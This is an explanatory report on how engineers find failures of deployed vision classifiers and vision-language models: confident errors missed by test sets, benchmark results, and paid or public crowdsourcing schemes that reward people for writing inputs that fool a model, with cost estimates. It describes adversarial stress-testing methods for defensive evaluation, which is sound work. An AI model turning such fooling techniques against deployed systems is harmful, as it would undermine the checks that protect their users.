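# Finding the Failures of Deployed Vision Systems: Crowdsourcing, Its Limits, and Systematic Test Generation

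## What counts as a failure of a vision system, and why do test sets miss some?

A computer vision system describes what an image shows. The simplest kind, an image classifier, picks one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "school bus" or "pneumonia". An object detector can label several objects in one image and draws a rectangle around each; a car can use one to locate pedestrians. A vision-language model takes an image and text, usually a question, and answers in text, so it needs no fixed list of labels. General-purpose assistants such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT work this way. Engineers train these systems on large collections of images with labels or captions, but the images the systems receive after deployment have no labels.

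Classifiers and detectors usually attach a *confidence score* between 0 and 1 to each label. A typical classifier computes one raw number per label, then rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1. A score of 0.97 for "cat" means that "cat" came out far ahead of the other labels, but not necessarily that 97 of every 100 such answers are right. Somebody has to compare the answers with the true labels to find out how many are. A vision-language model can write a confidence figure into its answer if the prompt asks for one.

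Engineers measure how good a system is by running it on a *test set*, a batch of images whose right answers they know and which they kept out of training. Usually they collect images from some source (a photo-sharing site, a hospital archive, the cameras of a fleet of cars) and set a random part aside. The system's accuracy is the share of those set-aside images it gets right. Accuracy is a sound estimate of how often the system is right on images from that source, but a much weaker guide to where it goes wrong.

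### Failure cases, failure modes and unknown unknowns

The *target system* is the vision system under test. Often the tester can only send it an image and read the answer. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) treats the system as a black box that returns a label and a confidence score, because end users in places like hospitals and courts often have no access to the model or its training data.

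Their example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs. In its training images, every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier can learn to use colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a photograph of a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

That photograph is a *failure case*, an input that the target system gets wrong although people agree on the right answer. White dogs in general are a *failure mode*, a describable group of inputs on which the system fails much more often than usual. An engineer can do little with one bad photograph, but if she knows the system often fails on white dogs, she knows which pictures to collect. The system may still get most inputs in a failure mode right. For example, if a detector misses 2% of pedestrians overall but 30% of those pushing a bicycle at night, people pushing bicycles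 at night are a failure mode.

The white dog is also an *unknown unknown*, a failure case on which the system is confident, so that its own confidence gives no warning. A *known unknown* is an error at low confidence: a cat half hidden by a curtain, say, which the classifier labels "dog" at 0.52. Lakkaraju and colleagues take both terms from Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. The line between them is a threshold $t$ that the system's designer picks. Write $c(x)$ for the label that the system returns for image $x$, $s(x)$ for its confidence and $o(x)$ for the true label. Then $x$ is an unknown unknown when

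$$c(x) \neq o(x) \quad \text{and} \quad s(x) > t.$$

A wrong answer with confidence 0.85 is an unknown unknown if the threshold $t$ is 0.8, but a known unknown if $t = 0.9$. Counts of unknown unknowns are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold.

### Who decides that the answer was wrong?

If half the viewers of a blurred photograph see a wolf and half see a husky, a vision system that gives either answer has not failed. Raters disagree more often than one might expect. The right answer also depends on what the system is asked to do. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether vision-language models can name the things in pictures, marks "dog" as wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise because it requires the breed, but "dog" would be good enough for an app that sorts pets from furniture.

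*Validation* means checking that a claimed failure case is real. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each image was clear enough to support the expected answer and no other. Separately, an annotator answered each question without knowing the expected answer. When the two answers differed, the team audited the item by hand and discarded it if they found a factual error or an ambiguous image. Items that every screening model got wrong went through a second human review, which makes sense because a wrong answer key can also make every model appear to fail.

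### Ordinary images and altered pixels

In a well-known kind of attack on vision systems, someone computes a small change to an image's pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, that flips the system's answer. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, compare such images to optical illusions for computers. These images matter where somebody is trying to deceive the system, but Aroyo and Paritosh argue that unmanipulated images that people can read reliably are more informative about its day-to-day performance.

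This report focuses on those everyday failures and on failures on composed scenes, which a person, a simulator or a generative model assembles from ordinary parts, such as a dog on a staircase seen from above at dusk. In both cases, a person can see what the image shows, and nobody has tuned its pixels to make the target system fail.

### Why a good score can sit on top of a bad failure

Divide the images from a source into groups. Group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the source, and the system is right on a fraction $a_g$ of it. The accuracy that a large random test set measures is

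$$A = \sum_g w_g\, a_g.$$

Total failure on group $g$ can lower $A$ by at most $w_g$. If one image in 5,000 shows a white dog, a system that gets every white dog wrong loses 0.02 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 images will contain about two of them. At 95% accuracy there are 500 errors in that test set, and nobody reading through them has much reason to notice that two belong together. (The same small shares make it expensive to hunt for errors by inspecting random images.)

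This matters more because systems fail more often on rare things than on common ones. Zhou and colleagues compared the difficulty of their questions with how frequent each answer's name is in a large vocabulary of web terms, a stand-in for how common the thing is. The easiest questions mostly had answers with the most frequent names, and the answers to harder questions tended to have rarer names. So the groups with the lowest $a_g$ tend to have the lowest $w_g$ as well, which is when the average is least informative.

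A larger random sample slowly improves coverage of rare groups, but it doesn't help with groups that the source lacks. Suppose the engineers of the cat-and-dog classifier set aside its test images from the same collection as its training images. The test set then contains no white dogs either, and the classifier scores 100%, even if the engineers add a million more images from that collection. In the formula, $w_g$ for white dogs is zero in the source but greater than zero on the street.

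Lakkaraju and colleagues write that such a mismatch can come from biased data collection, a difference in time or place, or a subtle shift in what the task means. They also assume that the resulting errors cluster in particular regions of the data, as the white dogs do. Aroyo and Paritosh point out that many test sets favour photographs whose subject is easy to identify and leave out the ambiguous scenes that occur in use. A system can then perform poorly on exactly the kind of examples that the test set lacks.

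ImageNet, the photo collection on which researchers trained and compared classifiers for most of the 2010s, is the best-known real case. *ShapeY* (2021) reports that by 2021 the best systems were approaching 99% on ImageNet's more lenient measure, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the system's top five. Yet networks trained on such photographs captured an object's overall shape only weakly, and relied mostly on colour, texture, local shape and context. *ShapeY* concludes that ImageNet does not test the ability that human object recognition mainly depends on. As in the white-dog example, the features occur together. Ordinary photographs of elephants nearly always show both the outline and the skin, so a network that uses only the skin can score as well as one that uses the outline.

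### Why deployment does not reveal the errors either

A deployed system receives images without correct labels, so using it does not by itself reveal the failures that testing missed. The system cannot distinguish its confident errors from its confident correct predictions, so someone outside it has to supply the true labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this source of true labels an oracle and allow it a fixed number of queries, because each label takes money or time.

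The usual way to spend such a budget is to send people the images on which the system is least sure, a method known as active learning. As Aroyo and Paritosh describe, people then check whether a photo shows a cat only when the model is uncertain. This works well for known unknowns, but reviewers never see the unknown unknowns. A photo service that reviews all labels with confidence below 0.6 will never review a white dog labeled "cat" at 0.97, and white dogs like it will again be missing from the reviewed labels when engineers use them to retrain the model. These errors go unrecorded unless a user notices and complains.

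### Silhouettes

Work from 2026 suggests that these problems are not limited to older systems, though how far the findings apply to the newest models varies.

In September 2026, news media reported on a study in the journal *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He of New York University's Grossman School of Medicine, and colleagues. The fullest account is dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* ("AI has serious weaknesses in recognising shapes"). The team compared people with more than 200 deep neural networks that varied widely in design and training method. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to separate outline from detail. Some pictures became solid black silhouettes, and others kept only a texture, such as fur, with no contour. In another set, many small objects filled the whole frame, which preserved their inner detail but destroyed the typical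 outline.

No network fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and errors across all conditions. The networks consistently trailed people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone, as Deutschlandfunk (2026) also reported. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still easily named the cat or the butterfly, but most networks failed, returning labels such as crossword puzzle, window grille, chain mail and nematode. Models trained on both images and text came closer to people overall but, according to dpa-AFX, lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

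These manipulations are crude and visible, so the images count as composed scenes rather than attacks on pixels. Crossword puzzle, chain mail and nematode are all ImageNet labels, which suggests that many of the 200 networks were classifiers with a fixed set of labels. The result is strong evidence about such classifiers but weaker evidence about the assistants that people now send photographs to.

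The news reports give no accuracy figures, but a related experiment does. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a 2026 article in *PLOS ONE*, used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the outer contour was the only cue to shape, people classified the shape correctly in 87% of trials, while five top-performing networks averaged 35%. The tasks differed, since the experimenters told people which cue to use but only measured the probability that the networks gave to each. But even when answers matching either the shape or the texture count as correct, the networks reach only 61%. Baker and Elder (2022) had already studied this weakness in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, which tested networks on animal silhouettes, including a variant that scrambled the arrangement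 of the parts but kept the local features.

### Naming things

WorldVQA tests the vision-language models themselves with 3,500 image-question pairs, in English or Chinese, across nine categories from wildlife to brands. Each correct answer is a specific name, such as "chestnut shortwing" for a bird or "iPhone 17 Pro" for a phone. No model reached 50% in early 2026, but newer models have since done so.

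| Developer | Zhou and colleagues, early 2026 | Kimi, July 2026 ("ForceAnswer" variant) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 47.4% | not listed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, 46.3% | Kimi K3, 51.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 36.8% | Claude Fable 5, 56.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, 28.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 41.8% |

The later figures come from Kimi (2026), the launch page of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. The two columns are not strictly comparable because the later variant, judging by its name, requires an answer to every question. Forced guesses alone would explain little of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 had declined to answer only 3.4% of the questions and GPT-5.2 only 5.4%. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026), a collection of mostly vendor-reported scores, lists a score of 58.1. Either way, the headline of The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent on basic visual entity*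 is out of date.

The label "basic" is doubtful, because most people cannot name a chestnut shortwing and Zhou and colleagues give no human score. The questions have agreed answers, so a wrong reply is a failure case, but many are not easy for people. The scores also don't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because the team ran all candidate questions past five leading models, dropped those that all five answered correctly and thinned out the other easy ones. All five models got about 28% of the final questions wrong. Moonshot built the test, and its own model came second. Gemini 3 Pro, which came first, had helped to vet the items, which would have raised its score if it rejected pictures of things it could not recognise.

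The results on confidence are more telling than the ranking. Zhou and colleagues asked five models to add a confidence from 0 to 100 to each answer, sorted the answers into bins by that figure, and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. The best of the five, Kimi K2.5, scored 37.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 44.0%, and one version of the open model Qwen3-VL 69.0%. Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was 95% or more on over 85% of the questions. If its accuracy was about the same as in the main test, 47.4%, then it answered more than a third of all questions wrongly with at least 95% confidence, even if all its right answers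 were among the confident ones. With the threshold at 95%, these errors are all unknown unknowns.

The best models score much higher on less selective tests. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led *Vision Evals* (2026), a set of tests by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, with an average of 89.4% over five tasks that include counting and reading text. *WorldBench* (2026), by contrast, collects 2,000 questions on varied images. It describes the questions as natural and intuitive for humans, but they were written by hand so that leading models would answer them wrongly. Such a set can show that failures exist but not how common they are, because its questions were written to produce them.

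## How do paid workers find a system's errors, and what does each error cost?

The simplest way to find a deployed system's errors is to draw some of its inputs at random, look at the answers and mark the wrong ones. The price depends on how rare the errors are. For a group with share $w_g$ of the inputs and accuracy $a_g$, an inspector needs on average

$$\frac{1}{w_g\,(1-a_g)}$$

inspections to meet one of the group's errors. For the white dogs of the previous section, that comes to about 5,000 images per error.

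The number of items a worker must inspect to find one error climbs quickly when the group is rare and the system gets most of it right. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) works through an example with web pages instead of images. A firm uses a classifier to keep its clients' advertisements off pages that contain hate speech, which make up less than 0.1% of the web. If the share is 0.1% and the classifier gets 5% of each class wrong, an inspector has to read about $1/(0.001 \times 0.05) = 20{,}000$ pages to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but the arithmetic only works if 95% is the accuracy.) The inspector also finds about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful.

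A worker has to read an average of 20,000 pages to find one miss. At ten seconds a page and 15 dollars an hour, that takes 56 hours and costs more than 800 dollars. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, she needs to read about 60,000 pages. Yet a billion pages contain about 50,000 of these misses, and a single advertisement next to a racist page can embarrass the company that paid for the ad.

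For this reason, the usual quality check uses stratified sampling instead of uniform sampling. Inspectors divide the range of confidence scores into equal bins and draw the same number of inputs from each. They see more low-confidence answers this way, so they find more errors. But most of these are known unknowns, errors that could already be expected from the low confidence scores.

### Paying people to beat a classifier

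Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to look for pages that the classifier would get wrong. They recruited these workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first version, workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had got wrong. To decide the bonus, the system compared the classifier's label for each page with one from a separate group of trusted people, so workers did not judge their own submissions.

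This version worked poorly, most obviously because the judges took from a few minutes to a few hours to respond. A worker who had sent in ten pages didn't know which, if any, had fooled the classifier, so she couldn't drop a bad idea or follow up a good one.

The team then made the system classify each page immediately, so that the worker could see the classifier's answer and decide whether it was wrong before submitting the page. She received provisional points at once, which turned into money if the judges agreed with her. In collection with a *model in the loop*, the searcher sees the target system's answer immediately and tries again until it fails.

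Workers also learned from the instant feedback which errors were easy to find. In the example above, the classifier wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless pages for every hateful page it misses. Both kinds of error earned a bonus, so workers mostly submitted harmless pages, which the firm hardly needed. Others cheated by submitting random addresses and claiming every time that the classifier was wrong. Such a claim takes seconds to make and pays even if the judges rarely accept it. If they accept one in 50 at the full bonus, each claim earns 1 cent on average, five times the base pay for an address.

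So the team split the job into two tasks. In one, workers looked only for offensive pages that the classifier labelled harmless, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it labelled offensive. In the first task, the system could reject any page that the classifier clearly labelled as hate speech, without a judge having to review it. Workers also found the narrower tasks easier to understand.

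The last change was to the size of the bonus. A worker now earned the full 50 cents only if the classifier was wrong with confidence close to 100%. An error at 75% confidence earned proportionally less. A page that the classifier got right with only 60% confidence also earned a small bonus, because it was still useful to the firm. The largest bonuses now went to unknown unknowns, the errors the firm wanted to find.

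Under the published rules, workers still earn as much for the tenth page of one kind as for the first. They also get no hint about where to look, whereas *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* shows them a simple rule that approximates the model's confident predictions.

### What the workers found

Attenberg and colleagues tested the final design on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, and had student interns check a stratified sample for comparison. For adult content, the interns found classifier errors in 16% of the pages they inspected, while more than 25% of the workers' submissions were classifier errors. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%.

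These percentages don't show that hunting is cheaper than inspecting, because the 9% counts every page an intern looked at, while the 27% leaves out the pages that workers looked at, tried and dropped before submitting one. The 27% isn't the classifier's error rate either, because the workers chose what to submit. The firm spent little per error, partly because it didn't pay workers for fruitless searching. At a 27% success rate, it received about 3.7 submissions per error, for which it paid less than 1 cent in base pay and at most 50 cents in bonus, plus the judges' time for four pages.

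The evidence on severity is stronger. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence. The stratified sample mostly contained near misses, pages close to the boundary between the two labels. Giving the interns more low-confidence pages would have raised their hit rate, but they would have found even fewer unknown unknowns.

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the workers had found failure modes or only isolated oddities. They trained a new model on some of the workers' finds and tested it on the rest. It did well, so the finds had something in common. It did badly on the errors from the stratified sample, and a model trained on those errors did badly on the workers' finds, so the two methods had evidently reached different kinds of error. But the workers' finds could also have been alike because workers kept submitting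 close variants of whatever had already earned them money, even if the underlying weakness was narrow.

### Asking questions that a vision system gets wrong

*Beat the Machine* is about web pages. The fullest account for images is *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021). Its target system was MoViE+MCAN, which won a 2020 competition in answering questions about photographs. Systems of this type preceded today's vision-language models. MoViE+MCAN scored 73.6% on the standard test, close to the 80.8% that people score, so the task looked nearly solved.

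The workers controlled only the question, because the photographs came from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. A worker could discover that the system miscounts the dogs in a picture, but not that it fails on white dogs unless the collection contained one. The workers in *Beat the Machine* could search the whole web. Aroyo and Paritosh later gave the public similar freedom to choose photographs in their CATS4ML challenge.

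To qualify, workers studied 11 examples of valid and invalid questions, then took a seven-question quiz on which they needed a perfect score. Anyone who failed got an explanation and one more try with different questions. The collection itself had three stages.

1. A worker saw a photograph, typed a question and immediately got the system's answer. If she judged it wrong, she reported a success and was done with that photograph. Otherwise she asked another question. She could skip the photograph after three failed questions and submit her work after ten. A magnifier let her inspect small details.
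2. Two other workers saw the photograph, the question and the system's answer, and said whether the answer was correct. They also said whether the question was valid, meaning that the image was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" fails because nobody needs the image. "What is the person doing?" fails if several people are doing different things. A third worker settled disagreements.
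3. Ten workers answered each surviving question from scratch, with "unanswerable" as one of the options. The team mixed in questions with known answers and barred anyone who failed this check three times.

A first-stage worker earned the bonus only if two other workers in the second stage confirmed that the question was valid and the answer was wrong.

Workers wrote 75,669 questions. They claimed success on 33,074 of them (43.7%), and validators confirmed 28,522 (37.7%), so about one claim in seven was false. A confirmed success took an average of 5.25 tries and 226 seconds, with medians of 4 tries and 167 seconds. At 5.25 tries each, however, 28,522 successes would require about 150,000 questions, twice the published total. The total may leave out some failed attempts, in which case the chance of success per question was nearer one in five than one in three.

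The time adds up:

$$28{,}522 \times 226\ \text{seconds} \approx 1{,}800\ \text{hours},$$

or about 45 working weeks for one person. That covers only the first stage. The second needed at least 66,000 judgements and the third 285,000 answers. If a judgement takes 20 seconds and an answer 15, the two stages add roughly another 1,550 hours, so checking the failures would take almost as long as finding them.

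The workers' questions were hard for the system but not for people, who scored 91.2% on them, higher than on the standard test. When asked for the brand of an LG television, three comparable systems answered Sony, Samsung and Samsung. Questions with a number as the answer rose from 12% of the standard test to 42% of the new one, while yes-or-no questions fell from 38% to 18%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that workers write more specific questions when they have to decide firmly whether an answer is wrong.

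A second image study, run at about the same time, found failures faster. In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) gave workers up to five tries per image and collected 243,000 questions in three rounds. A verified example took 61 seconds and 1.6 tries on average, and workers found over 80% of the examples within two tries, according to the paper's supplement. The share of verified errors was 38.1%, almost the same as the 37.7% reported by Sheng and colleagues.

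Two differences may explain part of the gap in time. Sheng and colleagues used photographs from the collection that supplied the system's training images, while Li and colleagues took theirs from web pages, films and social media. Li and colleagues also checked claims more leniently. Nine other workers answered each question, and the team rejected a claim if more than three gave the model's answer or if no two answers matched.

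### One system's failures, or everyone's?

MoViE+MCAN scored 10.3% on the questions that had fooled it. Sheng and colleagues then trained the same architecture again with a different seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices. The new model scored 26.6% on the same questions, although it did slightly worse than the original on the standard test.

(The original didn't score zero because people's answers to some questions varied, and the scoring presumably gave credit for matching some of them. On questions where all ten people agreed, it got about 0.1%.)

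Sheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Workers may have adapted to the quirks of the one model they worked with, or the twin may have had an advantage because of how it was selected. The team saved several versions of each new model during training and kept the one that did best on a held-out part of the new questions. They couldn't do that for the original model because they needed it to collect those questions.

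Selection would also produce a gap, even if workers had learned none of the original's quirks. A question entered the collection only if the original got it wrong. Any system of this type would get some of these questions wrong, but on others the right answer scored only slightly below the one the original chose, and a different seed can reverse that order. The twin therefore gets some of the close ones right, just as it would get wrong some questions that the original answered correctly.

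Most of the failures also occurred in other systems. The others that took both image and question scored between 25% and 34%. Always giving the most common answer for the type of question scores 27.4%, so even the twin's 26.6% is partly luck.

Errors peculiar to the original system still matter to the engineer who maintains it, because users encounter them. But they make it harder to tell whether a fix worked. If she retrains the system and its score on the collected failures rises from 10% to 27%, the increase doesn't show that the fix worked, because the twin scored 27% with no new training examples. To measure a repair, she needs fresh failures or a comparison with a system that she retrained without the fix.

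Li and colleagues guarded against such overfitting by picking one of three models at random to answer each question, so that no worker could study a single model for long. Those three models scored between 19% and 21% on the resulting questions. A fourth model, which had an older architecture and which no worker had attacked, scored about 20%. Here, too, the workers seem to have found weaknesses that the systems shared.

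They also retrained the three models after each round on the failures found so far. The average number of tries hardly changed, although retraining should have made each new round harder for the workers, and the time per success fell from 71 seconds in the first round to 54 in the second and 57 in the third. The workers apparently learned faster than the models did. Even with training data from all three rounds, one of the models rose only from 18.8% to 24.1%.

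A longer experiment on text, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), had a different outcome. Over 20 rounds, workers fooled a fixed model at a roughly constant rate, but their success rate fell when the team kept updating the model. So retraining can make failures harder to find, given enough rounds.

A system that has become harder to fool may not have improved in everyday use. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other tests of that kind, but worse on a varied set of ordinary ones. Part of a model's improvement can come from learning what people tend to ask when they try to fool it.

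### A formula for the cost

Suppose that one try takes time $\tau$ and the searcher earns an hourly wage $h$. A share $q$ of tries produces a real failure, and a share $f$ produces a false claim. Every claim, real or false, costs $k$ to validate. Each confirmed failure costs a further $b$ for the searcher's bonus and the reference answers. A share $d$ of the confirmed failures are duplicates of something already on the list. If the validators make no mistakes, the cost per distinct confirmed failure is

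$$C = \frac{1}{1-d}\left(\frac{h\tau + (q+f)\,k}{q} + b\right).$$

The numerator of the inner fraction is the cost of one try, including validation when the try leads to a claim. Dividing by $q$ gives the average cost per success.

This example assumes a wage of 15 dollars an hour and 48 seconds per try, so each try costs 20 cents. (Dividing the 226 seconds of Sheng and colleagues by 5.25 tries gives 43 seconds per try.) Their workers made false claims on about 6% of questions, so $f$ is 0.06. Two checks at 10 cents each make $k$ 20 cents, and a 15-cent bonus plus ten answers at 5 cents each make $b$ 65 cents. The example also assumes that half of the confirmed failures are duplicates. All amounts in the table are in dollars.

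| Share of tries that find a real failure | Search | Validation | Bonus and answers | Per confirmed failure | Per distinct failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 1.91 | 3.82 |
| 2% | 10.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 11.45 | 22.90 |
| 0.2% | 100.00 | 6.20 | 0.65 | 106.85 | 213.70 |

Searching accounts for about half of what a team pays per failure found when one try in five succeeds, and nearly all of it when one in 500 does. At that point, halving the success rate nearly doubles the cost. A team that has fixed the easy failures therefore pays more to find each remaining one.

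Validators also make mistakes, which lowers the quality of the finds. Suppose they wrongly confirm 5% of false claims. At a 20% success rate, about 1.5% of the "confirmed" failures are not real failures. That share rises to 13% at a 2% success rate and 60% at 0.2%. A validation procedure that is good enough for a weak system can therefore be useless for a strong one, even if the validators work just as carefully.

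The bonus is also a weaker incentive when successes are rare. A 15-cent bonus adds about $2.40 an hour for someone who needs 226 seconds per success, but only 11 cents an hour for someone who needs 80 minutes. Honest searching then earns almost nothing extra, while a bluff still takes only a few seconds. The obvious remedy is to pay for time and drop workers whose claims turn out to be false. Kaushik and colleagues did part of this. They paid 75 cents for five questions, whether or not any fooled the model, which was meant to equal $15 an hour. Each question that fooled the model earned another 15 cents, so a worker could at most double her pay. A separate group checked about a fifth of the questions, and the team discarded all of a worker's questions if at least 20% of those checked were faulty.

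The project's accounts provide a rough check on the table. The whole project, including pilot studies, cost about $50,000 and took seven months. It produced about 31,000 questions that fooled one of two models, at $1.60 each. That price includes the cost of a third group of workers who had no model to fool, but full validation would have raised it.

The duplicate rate $d$ is the hardest quantity to determine, because it depends on what the tester considers a repeat. If every new pair of image and question counts as distinct, $d$ is close to zero for the 28,522 failures that Sheng and colleagues collected. But an engineer looking for failure modes might group thousands of counting errors into a handful of findings. If she could sort the whole collection into 100 modes, the search time alone would cost about 270 dollars per mode at the same wage.

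Duplicates also become more common as workers learn what pays. In samples that Li and colleagues sorted by hand, counting questions made up 23% of the first round, 30% of the second and 35% of the third. The team had to check each worker's questions and remove repetitive ones. Reducing the bonus for each further error of the same kind would discourage duplicates, but someone would first have to recognise that the errors were of the same kind.

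### When success is rare or slow

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) measured the time workers took to find failures in a text task with low success rates. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions and marked the answers in the text, and three other people validated each question. When workers had a model in the loop and a bonus for fooling it, 1.86% of the questions were confirmed failures, and each failure took 4,863 seconds (81 minutes) of work. Without a model to try questions on, the success rate was a third as high, at 0.63%, and each failure took 2.4 times as long, at 11,537 seconds (more than three hours).

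In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe trying a similar task themselves. All three have postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. Working alone, they fooled the model 21 times, taking 25 minutes and 37 seconds per success.

| Study | Task | Time per success | Wages at 15 dollars an hour |
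|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Questions about images | 61 seconds | 0.26 dollars |
| Sheng and colleagues | Questions about images | 226 seconds | 0.94 dollars |
| Romero Diaz and colleagues, working alone | Questions about text | 26 minutes, before verification | 6.40 dollars |
| Bartolo and colleagues, model in the loop | Questions about text | 81 minutes | 20.30 dollars |
| Bartolo and colleagues, no model in the loop | Questions about text | 192 minutes | 48.10 dollars |

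Unlike the crowdworkers, the linguists were slow because each question took them a long time. Over 40% of the questions they wrote alone fooled the model (a high $q$), but each took about 11 minutes (a very high $\tau$). Their success rate was far higher than that of the workers of Bartolo and colleagues, who succeeded on fewer than one question in 50, but they were only about three times faster per success. The samples are small, the passages differed, and nobody had verified the 21 successes when they were counted.

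The three linguists improved with practice. In successive solo sessions, the share of their questions that fooled the model rose from zero to 44%, then 50%, then 61%. Working together didn't help. Sessions with two people took 46 minutes of working time per success, and sessions with three took 1 hour and 13 minutes, though the second figure is based on only five successes. The linguists often disagreed about which questions would work, and they suspect that these debates took up the extra time.

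Their report also shows that workers can game the scoring without bad faith. The platform compared the model's answer with the linguists' by counting shared words, and it accepted an answer with enough overlap even if a crucial part was missing. The linguists noticed that the model tended to give short answers, so they began to ask for the "full location" of a television plot, where a short answer would be incomplete. They reported that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little help in real use. Sheng and colleagues asked validators whether the image was necessary and sufficient to answer the question, which excludes nonsense but not questions that no user would ask.

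### Current models

All of these timings come from 2021 and 2022, and the systems tested were much weaker than current ones. A search, though not exhaustive, found no figures from 2025 or 2026 on how many tries or minutes a person needs to fool a current vision-language model.

The nearest recent results measure how accurate models are, but not how long a person takes to think of a question that a model gets wrong. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), machines wrote questions about images and human reviewers confirmed that the questions were answerable. On the hardest kind, proprietary models got 27% to 38% right and open-weight models 10% to 16%, so there are many questions that current models get wrong. The hand-written questions of WorldBench show that people can still write such questions, but not whether they can write one in four minutes.

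Finding a failure probably costs more now than it did in 2021. Many of the failures then came from counting and reading text, and the leading model now does well on Roboflow's tests, which include both. Text models changed in a similar way earlier. Bartolo and colleagues compare their success rate of 1.86% with the 8.8% an earlier study recorded against an older model, and they attribute the drop to a more robust model and stricter validation. If the success rate against vision-language models has fallen by a similar factor, from about 20% of tries to 4%, the search cost in the table above rises from $1 to $5 per confirmed failure. The true cost could be well above or below $5, and measuring it would require timing paid workers as they test a current model.

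## What do public challenges and users' reports turn up?

A company that doesn't want to pay for every hour of searching can offer the public prizes or credit for finding failures, or it can wait for users to complain. Both cost little until submissions arrive and somebody has to check them. The company also has less control over where people look than if it paid them by the hour.

### Ten people and nine million photographs

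In a challenge called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), Google invited the public to find errors in Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs that uses about 20,000 different labels. A machine assigned the labels and people checked only a small portion of them, so some were bound to be wrong. *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the challenge.

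To keep the task manageable, Google limited the search to 23 labels: objects such as "canoe" and "muffin", events such as "funeral", roles such as "nurse", and a few looser ideas such as "smile". Participants submitted a photograph with a label they thought the machine had got wrong, either by attaching "muffin" to something else, for example, or by failing to attach "bird" to a bird. Aroyo and Paritosh explain that a participant scored if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models.

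(Google's pages disagree on the details. Aroyo and Paritosh mention 24 labels and a 2020 conference, while the later paper has 23 labels and a 2021 conference. Paritosh (2021), in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, names version 6 of Open Images instead of version 4. The figures here follow the 2024 paper.)

Ten people submitted more than 14,000 photograph-label pairs. Of these, 13,683 followed the rules, and 10,668 remained after the team removed duplicates. So 22% of the valid submissions were duplicates, even though two different photographs of the same kind of mistake counted as distinct.

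The label "bird" accounts for 26% of the unique pairs, and the five most popular labels for 62%. Participants chose which labels to work on, and Parrish and colleagues suggest that birds were popular partly because the collection has many of them and they are easy to browse. "Nurse" has only 45 pairs, but this is not evidence that the models recognize nurses better than birds.

### How many of the submissions were failures?

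Professional raters in the United States, India and Canada judged whether the label in each pair applied, answering yes, no or unsure. Each pair received 19 ratings. The team also ran six Google classifiers on all the pairs. It then sent 8,326 pairs to a second group of raters, 14 per pair, because at least one classifier had disagreed with the majority or the first raters had disagreed among themselves.

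The team treated a pair as settled if at least 66% of the combined ratings were the same. By this rule, 6,564 pairs (61.5%) were settled and 4,104 (38.5%) were ambiguous. The settled pairs divide as follows.

| Classifiers that got the pair wrong | Pairs | Share of settled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,784 | 27.2% |
| 1 | 1,207 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 1,426 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 578 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 472 | 7.2% |
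| 5 | 387 | 5.9% |
| All 6 | 710 | 10.8% |

(The paper prints 2.7% for the 472 pairs, but 472 of 6,564 is 7.2%.)

So 4,780 pairs, or 72.8% of the settled ones and 45% of all unique submissions, fooled at least one classifier. These figures slightly overstate how well the participants did, because the six classifiers include models that Google had used to label Open Images, and a participant could find such a model's mistake by reading the existing label.

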